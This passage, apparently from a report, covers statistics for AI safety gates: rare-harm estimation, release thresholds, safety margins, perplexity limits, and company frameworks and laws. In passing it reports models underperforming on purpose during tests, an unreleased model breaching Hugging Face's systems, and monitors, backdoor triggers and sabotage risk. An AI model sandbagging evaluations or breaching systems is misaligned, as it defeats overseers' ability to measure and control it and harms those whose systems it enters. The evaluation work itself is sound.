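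Zhou does not claim that extreme value theory is unsuitable for language models. The study also does not directly refute the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, because it measures how toxic individual replies are, while they analyse how likely each prompt is to draw a harmful reply. They also assume the shape of the tail instead of estimating it, which makes their forecasts less noisy but unreliable if the assumption is wrong. Their ten highest scores are far too few to check the assumption, given that 100 scores gave misleading results in Zhou's pilot.

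### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

Another approach is to make the rare behaviour common, count it, and correct for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use this method, called importance sampling, to estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to one prompt. They alter the model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse, sample replies from this unsafe version and weight each harmful reply by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it:

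estimate = (1/k) · Σ h(x) · p(x) / q(x)

Here k is the number of replies, h(x) is 1 if reply x is harmful and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are its probabilities under the original and unsafe models. Suppose the unsafe model gives a harmful reply one time in ten, and each harmful reply is 10,000 times less likely under the original. About 50 of 500 replies from the unsafe model will be harmful, so the estimated rate for the original model is 50/500 × 1/10,000, or one in 100,000. With ordinary sampling from the original model, it would take about 100,000 replies to get one harmful reply.

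Angell and colleagues' method matched ordinary sampling on a set of 313 harmful requests with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It could estimate probabilities of a harmful reply of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies. They checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt and left out prompts for which none of those samples was harmful. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of the method's accuracy at one in a million.

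The method can also miss harm that the unsafe version rarely produces. If the original model can fail in an unusual way that the altered activations do not encourage, most runs will contain no example of it and the estimate will be too low, even if the average looks stable. Testers also need a grader that recognises harmful replies and access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack.

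Angell and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token. When they randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. False alarms may account for part of the increase, since wrongly flagging one in 10,000 harmless replies would be enough to flag 63% of the requests at least once.

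The most important result from Angell and colleagues for a pass or fail gate may be that rewording a request can greatly change the estimated risk. They had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request, rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 from about 10⁻⁶ to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from users who ask for the same thing differently. They then estimated risk over many wordings. Estimates from 30% of the prompts predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well, but all those prompts came from the same rewriting process.

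### Estimating one-in-a-billion outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods at much lower rates, using models small enough to measure the true rates by brute force. The models had one, two and four layers, and each rate was how often a chosen token was the model's top prediction on random inputs. They ran over four billion inputs and picked tokens with true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method had to estimate these rates with at most 65,536 model calls.

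"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two kinds of methods for estimating how often a model produces a particular rare token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, while the other methods extrapolate from the model's internal activations. One extrapolation method splits each activation into two parts and recombines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real examples into about four billion artificial ones, but it assumes that the two parts are independent.

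Importance sampling gave the better estimates, but Wu and Hilton still see a need for methods that do not search for inputs that trigger the behaviour, because some of these inputs are practically impossible to find. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that produced a particular output, but the probability of that output would be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. A model that misbehaves only on a secret password would pose a similar search problem.

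Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same benchmark and questioned how the methods had been scored. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which testers of a real model would not know. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often estimated exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no input that produced them. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the rates, especially for the rarest tokens.

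Parulekar and Liu propose a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It simulates many activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, generates new ones near them and repeats. If it keeps a tenth in each of nine rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination did better. The new method also severely underestimated some probabilities, which they traced to a mismatch between the assumed and real distributions of activations.

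For a safety gate, an estimate of zero would produce a false pass, so a method that tends to overestimate the risk is safer even if it is less accurate on average. Neither study shows that any of these methods works on a large model. Both estimate the chance of a single token, whereas a catastrophic action by an AI agent could involve thousands of tokens and many steps. Testers would also have no brute-force answer to check the estimate against.

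## Who should set the limit and the accepted error rates, and how?

Testers can estimate how often a model misbehaves, but someone has to decide what rate is acceptable and how large a chance of a false pass to accept. Both decisions depend on how the harm from releasing an unsafe model compares with the harm from delaying a safe one. If the first is 100 times as great, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, a developer should release it only if the evidence is at least 100 times as likely to come from a safe model as from an unsafe one. The main argument for letting someone other than the developer set the limit is that the public bears much of the harm from a false pass, while the developer bears the losses from a delay.

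### Three choices behind one number

A rule such as "release if at most 1% of replies are harmful" combines three choices. The limit is the highest true harm rate the decision-maker will accept. The accepted false-pass rate is how often a model at that limit may pass the evaluation. The cut-off is the observed result at which a model fails.

Once the decision-maker has chosen the limit, the false-pass rate and the number of trials, they can calculate the cut-off. With a 1% limit, a 5% false-pass rate and 628 trials, for example, the cut-off is two harmful replies, an observed rate of only 0.32%. An announced cut-off is hard to interpret without the limit. "At most one harmful reply in 100" gives a 5% false-pass rate if the limit is about 4.7%, but a 74% false-pass rate if the limit is 1%.

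The limit affects the number of trials required far more than the false-pass rate does. A test that allows no failures requires 299 trials for a 1% limit and a 5% false-pass rate. Cutting the limit to 0.1% raises that to 2,995 trials, while cutting the false-pass rate to 0.5% raises it only to 528.

### Deriving the rule from costs

Suppose that a model is either unsafe or acceptably safe. Releasing it has an expected cost of P(unsafe) times the cost of a false pass, and stopping it has an expected cost of P(safe) times the cost of a false stop. Release is the cheaper choice when

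P(unsafe) / P(safe) ≤ 1 / R

where R, the loss ratio, is the cost of a false pass divided by the cost of a false stop. The probabilities are those that hold after the test. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the test are the odds before it, O, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result, Λ. The result therefore has to satisfy

Λ ≤ 1 / (R · O)

Kaur considers a regulator who sets R at 100 and starts from even odds, so O is 1 and the result must cut the odds to a hundredth. If the safe model's harm rate is half the unsafe model's, this requires the 915 clean trials given earlier when the unsafe rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

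The number of trials grows only with the logarithm of R. Raising R from 100 to 10,000 doubles the number of trials from 915 to 1,829, whereas lowering the unsafe rate from 1% to 0.01% multiplies it by about 100. Two people who disagree by a factor of ten about how bad a false pass would be may therefore still agree on a test, if they agree on the harm rate that matters.

Requiring 915 clean trials would stop almost every good model, because a model with a harm rate of 0.5% has only a 1% chance of completing that many without a failure. The cost rule allows some harmful replies. Each one doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, and about 138 more clean replies cancel it out. Testers who continue until the odds have fallen a hundredfold will pass the 0.5% model after about 2,980 trials on average. This is the same calculation as an e-value that compares a harm rate of 0.5% with 1%, with the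 boundary at 100 instead of 20, so a model at 1% has at most a 1% chance of ever passing.

The loss ratio also determines which false-pass rate is low enough. If a gate passes unsafe models with probability α and safe ones with probability π, a pass multiplies the odds of an unsafe model by α/π. The cost rule then requires

α ≤ π / (R · O)

The test that allows one failure in 473 trials passes a model with a 1% failure rate about 5% of the time and one with a 0.1% rate about 92% of the time. If the two rates were equally likely beforehand, a model that passes is about 18 times as likely to have the lower rate. Releasing it is then justified only if a false pass is no more than 18 times as bad as a false stop. If a false pass is 100 times as bad, the false-pass rate would have to be about 0.9%. A developer who adopts the customary 5% has implicitly chosen such a ratio, perhaps without considering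 whether it suits the harm in question.

For simplicity, the rule treats all unsafe models as equally harmful. A model with a 30% harm rate would usually do more damage than one with a 1.1% rate, so a fuller calculation would treat models with higher rates as more harmful.

### How the prior can decide the verdict

The odds before the test matter as much as the loss ratio, because the formula uses only their product. The table shows how many clean trials a developer needs for different starting beliefs, with R kept at 100 and the safe model again at half the unsafe rate.

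| Probability of an unsafe model before the test | Unsafe rate 1% | Unsafe rate 0.1% | Unsafe rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 21 | 201 |
| 10% | 478 | 4,813 | 48,156 |
| 50% | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| 90% | 1,351 | 13,595 | 136,038 |

A developer who thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is unsafe would release it after two clean replies. At 0.9%, the rule requires no test. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the decision to release depends almost entirely on how confident the developer was before testing.

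Priors also differ in how they distribute probability across possible harm rates. Under the uniform prior described earlier, 298 clean trials leave a 5% chance that the rate exceeds 1%. Under Kaur's even odds between 1% and 0.5%, the same trials leave an 18% chance that the model has the unsafe rate of 1%.

With R at 100, the two priors can lead to opposite decisions from the same data. After 700 clean trials, the chance of a rate above 1% is less than 0.1% under the uniform prior, so the developer should release the model. Under Kaur's prior, the chance that the model is the unsafe one is still about 3%, which is too high for release. Under the uniform prior, 459 clean trials are enough for release, even though that prior starts with a 99% chance that the model is over the limit. Most of that probability is on rates such as 20% or 60%, which a few dozen clean trials rule out. Kaur's two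 rates are so close together that telling them apart takes many more trials.

Neither prior is neutral. A developer could base a prior on experience, such as the share of earlier models that turned out to exceed the limit, but a new training method may make that record irrelevant. Kaur asks developers to publish the loss ratio, the prior odds, the threshold these imply, and the likelihood ratio the test achieved, so that readers can apply their own prior.

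### Sizing a safety margin

A model that passes today may exceed the limit before its next test, because the developer keeps training it or users find better ways to draw out its abilities. Developers can allow for this by setting the failing score well below the limit. Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds for this purpose.

One way to size the margin for a capability test is to work in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, since percentages cannot keep doubling. If the developer expects the odds of success to grow by a factor G before the next test, and better elicitation to multiply them by a factor E, then today's true odds must satisfy

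odds today ≤ odds at the limit / (G · E)

Suppose the limit is a 50% success rate on a set of dangerous tasks, which is odds of 1, and the developer allows for two factors that could each double the odds. Today's odds can then be at most 1/4, a success rate of 20%. The developer must also allow for sampling error. With 100 independent tasks, the exact 95% upper bound stays below 20% only if the model succeeds on 13 or fewer. A model that succeeds on 14% or more of the tasks therefore fails the evaluation, even though the limit is 50%.

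More trials reduce only the allowance for sampling error. With 400 tasks, the model could succeed on up to 66, or 16.5%, and still pass, but the cut-off would stay below 20% however many tasks were used. The margin also causes false stops. A model with a true success rate of 15% today would fail the 100-task test about 65% of the time.

The two growth factors are much harder to estimate than the sampling error. Developers can estimate progress from the scores of successive models, and the effect of elicitation by retesting an old model with newer tools. In the earlier example of GPT-4 Turbo and software flaws, better scaffolding raised success from 5% to 71%, which multiplies the odds by about 47. To stay under a 50% limit after a jump of that size, a model would need a true success rate of at most about 2% today, even without allowing for progress. A margin based on typical improvements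 would have been far too small in this case, but a margin based on this case would stop many models that never come near the limit.

### Limits on risk and limits on capability

So far the limit has been a rate on a test, but people ultimately care about harm in the world. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses limits that refer to that harm directly. A risk threshold sets a maximum likelihood for harm of a given severity. For example, it might require that a model raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by no more than a certain number of percentage points. A capability threshold instead specifies an ability that, if a model has it, requires the developer to add safeguards.

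Other industries use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such thresholds, operators must often reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

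Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds would tie companies' decisions to harm to other people. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would also let a developer apply the same standard to cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas separate capability thresholds may allow more risk in one area than in the other. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to look at a risk estimate and then decide that it is acceptable.

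Koessler and colleagues recommend setting risk thresholds first, using them to help choose capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. A risk model links the two by tracing the steps from a capability to a harm. Their main objection to relying on risk thresholds directly is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. A risk threshold may also give companies a reason to produce low estimates.

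A simple risk model shows how much can depend on that link. Suppose society accepts an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a very damaging cyberattack. Fifty groups a year would attempt one, and each group's chance of success rises by one in 1,000 if the model completes a difficult step for it. If the model completes the step with probability q, the added risk is about

50 · q · 0.001

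which stays within the threshold if q is at most 2%. Showing that with 95% confidence takes 149 trials without a success. If the number of groups were five, the capability limit would be 20% and the test would need 14 trials. If it were 500, the limit would be 0.2% and the test would need 1,497. A tenfold error in one input of the risk model therefore matters more than the choice between any of the statistical methods for computing a bound.

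Leaving out the likelihood of harm doesn't solve this problem. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies mostly ask whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and neglect how likely that harm is, which can make capability thresholds too strict. A threshold could also be too lax if many more people than expected wanted to misuse the model.

Later work mostly keeps this compromise. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, calls risk thresholds the most direct link to effects on society but considers them hard to use without historical data or well-understood ways of failing. It favours capability thresholds for now. It also mentions outcome-based thresholds, for which testers ask whether a model would uniquely enable a specific route to an intolerable result. The compromise obviously appeals to companies, which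 have more control over a limit on test scores than over a limit on harm to the public. But the technical objection to risk thresholds is sound, and for the rarest harms, testing provides little of the evidence a risk estimate would need.

### Acceptable risk as a political choice

Even with a perfect risk estimate, someone must still decide how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues identify three judgements behind any threshold for acceptable risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to consider the cost of safeguards, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. They consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the thresholds, and mention public consultation as one way to involve the people affected.

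The choice of decision-maker matters because a decision-maker's own loss ratio can differ from society's. Suppose a false pass does society 100 times as much harm as a false stop, but the developer bears only 5% of the harm from a false pass and all of the harm from a false stop. The developer's own ratio is then 5. In Kaur's example with a 1% unsafe rate, even an honest developer following that ratio would stop testing after 320 clean trials instead of 915. A regulator may set the ratio too high if it would be blamed for an accident but not for delaying a useful product.

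*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the responses of 166 experts to some or all of 98 statements in autumn 2024. The experts generally agreed that several parties should set thresholds and that neither companies nor governments should do so alone. They also wanted outsiders to be able to verify thresholds and authorities to be able to enforce them. Many pointed to conflicts of interest, including the danger that companies would underestimate risks to stay below a limit. The experts agreed that thresholds need a justification, but they did not agree on what would justify a specific one.

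The survey is stronger evidence for shared responsibility than for any particular number. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that its questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Schuett also wrote *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* with two people who work in the same field of policy research, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence for the approach.

The work could be divided according to the three choices behind a gate. A public body could set the limit and either the loss ratio or a false-pass rate based on that ratio, after hearing from the people who would bear the harm and those who would lose the benefits. The developer could choose the number of trials, since a larger test mainly protects its own good models from false stops. The testers would then calculate the cut-off and publish it before the first trial. Kaur recommends that developers register their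 decision criteria in advance and that independent evaluators check whether the design supports the claim. The prior is a factual judgement, but the developer has a stake in it, so it also needs an outside check.

### The proposal to limit perplexity

In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit on something developers can measure much more precisely than risk. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens, it is

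exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p_i )

where p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better predictor has a lower value. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss, which developers track during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text.

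Pachocki thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from this ability, and he published OpenAI's own figures. Under the proposal, laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, made a similar call for agreed limits a week later (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

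Every token of the test text contributes to the average, so the sampling error can be very small. Comparisons between companies are less exact because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, scores also depend on the data and on how a model divides text into tokens. Mowshowitz still considers the measure highly useful, particularly for following one company's models over time.

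The larger difficulty is that perplexity doesn't capture all of a model's capabilities. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code through rewards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 compared with 149.

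A limit between the losses of those last two models would stop GPT-4.5 and pass o3. If the dangerous level of capability were a score of 140, the first decision would be a false stop and the second a false pass, even with no sampling error. Measuring the loss more precisely would only make both errors happen more consistently.

Kaplan also objects that developers could change their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of behaviour that departs from human intentions. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds Anthropic's concern that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

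Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the capability of the best such models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading closed models, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over, especially once companies could improve their models only through later training and more computation per answer.

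These objections apply to using perplexity as the sole limit, not to publishing it. Kaplan proposes tracking it together with a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research. Koessler and colleagues would use the computation spent on training, another precise but distant proxy for risk, only as a first filter to select models for closer examination. Perplexity could be a similar filter, with a large fall in loss triggering a full set of capability tests. The filter would need a second trigger for reinforcement learning, since o3 had roughly the same loss as GPT-4o and would not have triggered the tests.

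## What do safety frameworks, laws and standards say about sample sizes and error rates?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states in its main safety framework how many trials a test needs, what confidence level a pass requires, how often a false pass is acceptable or how to treat a rerun. In these voluntary frameworks, both companies describe dangerous levels of capability mostly in words and leave the verdict to senior staff. California and the European Union have binding laws for developers of the most capable models, but the laws largely require developers to describe and follow their own procedures. The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further than either framework by naming sample size and statistical power as parts of a sound evaluation.

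### Anthropic's thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect in July and has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems that people rely on in high-stakes settings, and one concerns the automation of research. At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. It writes that it cannot yet be highly specific in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

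The research threshold contains the most numbers. A model crosses it if Anthropic determines either that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or that AI progress has accelerated dramatically. To meet the second condition, Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the rate of progress in overall capability, compared with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling and that continuing the trend would accelerate progress further.

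Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the combined gain in a year would be about 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity may speed up progress by much less.

The policy does not specify how precisely Anthropic must measure these rates, and three generations are a small sample. Suppose measured progress in any one generation has a standard deviation of 30% of the normal rate. If a new generation shows twice the average progress of the three before it, a rough 95% range for the true ratio is 1.1 to 2.9. Comparing with the fastest past period adds a bias, because the fastest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. This raises the threshold for declaring a doubling and makes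 a false pass more likely.

Under version 3.4, the threshold also would not apply if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of rapid self-improvement, and it concedes that the threshold has been difficult to make measurable.

Version 2.2, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, kept an October 2024 requirement that Anthropic make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Weak evidence therefore counted against the model, as in a statistical test that assumes the model is over the limit. Under version 3.4, by contrast, a model crosses the research threshold only if Anthropic determines that it has, so a model with noisy measurements could be treated as below the threshold by default. The words "expect" and "plausible" lower the burden of proof, since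 Anthropic can act on a forecast and does not need to prove what caused the acceleration.

The evidence was already getting harder to judge under the older rule. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

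The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed as well. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. In version 3.4, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers do not. It does promise to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

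Anthropic plans to keep its filters for biological and chemical misuse at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it introduced for that purpose. This resembles a non-inferiority test, but the plan doesn't set a margin (the largest acceptable decline), so testers can't calculate the sample size they need. If the margin were two percentage points and both filters stopped 95% of attacks, for example, testers would need about 1,470 independent attacks on each filter for a 5% false-pass rate and 80% power.

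### OpenAI's indicative thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In each area, OpenAI defines a High level of capability, which requires stronger security or safeguards before release, and a Critical level, which also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI first runs automated tests called scalable evaluations. Each has an indicative threshold, a score chosen beforehand to signal that a model may have reached the High or Critical level. The framework does not list these scores or the number of tasks.

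The number of tasks can affect whether a model scores above or below a threshold. Suppose the indicative threshold is a 50% success rate and a model's true rate is 60%. The model would score below the threshold about 13% of the time on 20 independent tasks, but only about 2% of the time on 100. A reader who knows the threshold but not the number of tasks cannot work out this chance of error.

OpenAI aims for evaluations with high precision and high recall. Recall is the share of dangerously capable models that the evaluations flag, so a recall of 95% means a false-pass rate of 5%. Precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerously capable, which depends on how common such models are. If the evaluations flag 95% of dangerously capable models and 5% of the others, precision is 95% when half of all models are dangerously capable but only 68% when one in ten is.

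OpenAI gives no target for either quantity, and it would struggle to measure them because few models have reached these levels. If an evaluation flagged all five of five models known to have a capability, the 95% lower bound on its recall would be only 55%. A company could instead estimate recall from models it had trained to have the capability, as with the positive controls described earlier, but it would have to assume that ordinary models respond the same way.

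The definitions of the levels also leave room for interpretation. A model reaches the High level for biology if it gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A direct test would compare people who have the model with people who do not. Suppose 10% of people succeed at a stand-in task without the model, and the model makes no difference. With a 5% false-pass rate and 80% power, the study would need about 110 people in each group to rule out an increase of ten percentage points, and about 445 to rule out an increase of five. The company therefore has to decide how large an increase counts as "meaningful" before it can choose the size of the study.

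OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is reached if AI produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, for example) and keeps this up for several months. A superhuman research agent would also meet the definition. Anthropic and OpenAI measure progress differently, but if their measures agreed, progress at three times the previous rate would count as dramatic acceleration for Anthropic and would not meet OpenAI's speed criterion.

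After the automated tests, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can accept the result or order a deep dive, such as testing by outside experts or a laboratory study. A deep dive is a sensible answer to an inconclusive test, but its effect on the error rate depends on when the group orders one. Suppose the automated tests miss 5% of dangerous models, and a deep dive wrongly clears 20% of those they flag. If the group orders deep dives only for flagged models and accepts their verdict, the total false-pass rate is

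5% + 95% · 20% = 24%

If it orders them only for models that passed, and stops any model that fails either stage, the false-pass rate falls to 5% · 20% = 1%. The framework allows both uses and does not specify how to combine the results. The group reaches its verdict by judging all the evidence together, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

OpenAI's framework sets conditions to make tests less likely to underestimate a model's abilities. Testers should use the strongest settings and the best available tools, with a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model appears to underperform deliberately, testers should find a way around this or use a conservative upper bound on its true performance. The framework does not specify how conservative that bound must be.

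The rules for safeguards have the same gap. OpenAI promises to choose a measure of effectiveness and a threshold for each safeguard, and its examples include how often a monitor detects misuse and how much effort a red team needs to succeed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an article on the blog AI Lab Watch, objects that the safeguard sections generally don't say how sure OpenAI must be that the protections work. The writer concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment", though clearly better than the one it replaced.

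### How OpenAI judged Astra

OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that, after further evaluations, the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

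OpenAI therefore took the cautious default of treating the model as over the limit until shown otherwise. But the meaning of "rule out" depends on how much confidence testers require. Suppose a test has 100 independent tasks and the limit is a 20% success rate. If a model succeeds on 14 tasks, the upper bound on its success rate is just above 20% at 95% confidence and about 18% at 80% confidence, so testers could rule out the capability only at the lower confidence level.

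The Preparedness Framework calls for a halt to further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI stopped the Astra work that did not yet meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that some training and evaluation met the new requirements, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. Whether this partial pause satisfied the rule depends on when the safeguards counted as specified.

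OpenAI was more exact about monitoring. If its system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. Otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. An auditor could check the rule's deadline, default and consequence against the records. However, the rule doesn't specify how often the monitor misses a real violation.

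OpenAI announced in the same post that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the change followed the Astra findings and an incident in which another unreleased model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any leading model's reinforcement learning, and said OpenAI was working on a framework to codify this.

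### Google DeepMind's alerts and xAI's numerical limits

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, at version 3.1 since April 2026, uses alert thresholds to warn the company before a model reaches a critical capability level. An early alert allows for progress between tests and also gives some protection against sampling error, though how much depends on the number of trials. If the alert were set at 20%, a model with a true success rate of 25% would score below it on 50 independent tasks about 16% of the time.

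xAI put numbers directly into its criteria for release. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It also required a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model lies under pressure.

Anyone can compare a published score with such a limit, but to calculate the false-pass rate they also need to know the number of queries and whether the limit applies to the observed or the true rate. The table assumes that the limit applies to the observed rate and that the queries are independent.

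| Restricted queries | Most answers allowed | Passes at a true rate of 5% | Passes at a true rate of 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 36% | 19% |
| 100 | 4 | 44% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 49 | 48% | under 0.1% |

A larger test catches the 8% model far more reliably, but a model exactly at the limit passes almost half the time. To reduce that chance to 5%, a tester with 1,000 queries could allow at most 38 answers, or 3.8%. The shortest test that could do so has 59 queries, and a model passes only if it answers none of them.

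A clear numerical limit can also be lenient. A model that lied in 45% of MASK's cases would be within xAI's limit for dishonesty, and a large test would confirm this with high confidence. A developer has to justify the limit itself on grounds other than statistics.

### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) legally requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds for identifying capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks. The state can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

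OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to meet SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and deals with SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents.

In its governance framework, OpenAI sorts the risks from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control into three tiers each. It calls the cyber thresholds measurable and says the weapons tiers quantify capability, but it defines the tiers in words rather than numbers. Tier 2 for cyberattacks, for example, requires "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". The framework contains no sample sizes, confidence levels or error rates. OpenAI promises appropriate safety margins but doesn't say how large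 they are. It has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, where it expects to rely more on monitoring after release.

OpenAI's frameworks give their clearest numbers for the size of a harm. The governance framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. The Preparedness Framework sets a much higher minimum of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Neither document states how likely such a harm may be before OpenAI must stop, so neither sets a complete risk threshold.

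OpenAI's document is only a public summary of the safety framework it maintains for the EU. The unpublished version may contain the missing statistics. Outside readers cannot check this, but EU regulators may be able to.

The law may also discourage companies from publishing precise rules. A developer that promised at least 299 clean trials for every new model would break its own framework, and risk a penalty, if it ran only 280. If it had promised a holistic judgement instead, a violation would be much harder to detect. A regulator could remove this incentive to be vague by requiring every developer to state an error rate and a rule for reruns, while letting each choose its own tests.

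The EU's AI Act legally requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable models, to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign it agree to define risk tiers and acceptance criteria in advance, and to include a safety margin for later improvements and for tests that fail to bring out a model's full capabilities.

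The Code is also more specific about evaluation, calling for internal validity (the result is accurate under the test conditions), external validity (the result carries over to other conditions) and reproducibility. Its examples for internal validity include large enough samples and measures of statistical significance and power. Evaluators who follow the Code have to ask the right questions, but "large enough" has no fixed meaning without a limit and an error rate.

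New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, is due to take effect in January 2027. GovAI notes that company frameworks were a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the EU's rules. The companies already had thresholds, safeguards and published procedures but not statistical guarantees, which helps explain why the laws put less emphasis on guarantees than on the other three.

| Document | Binding? | What it asks for |
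|---|---|---|
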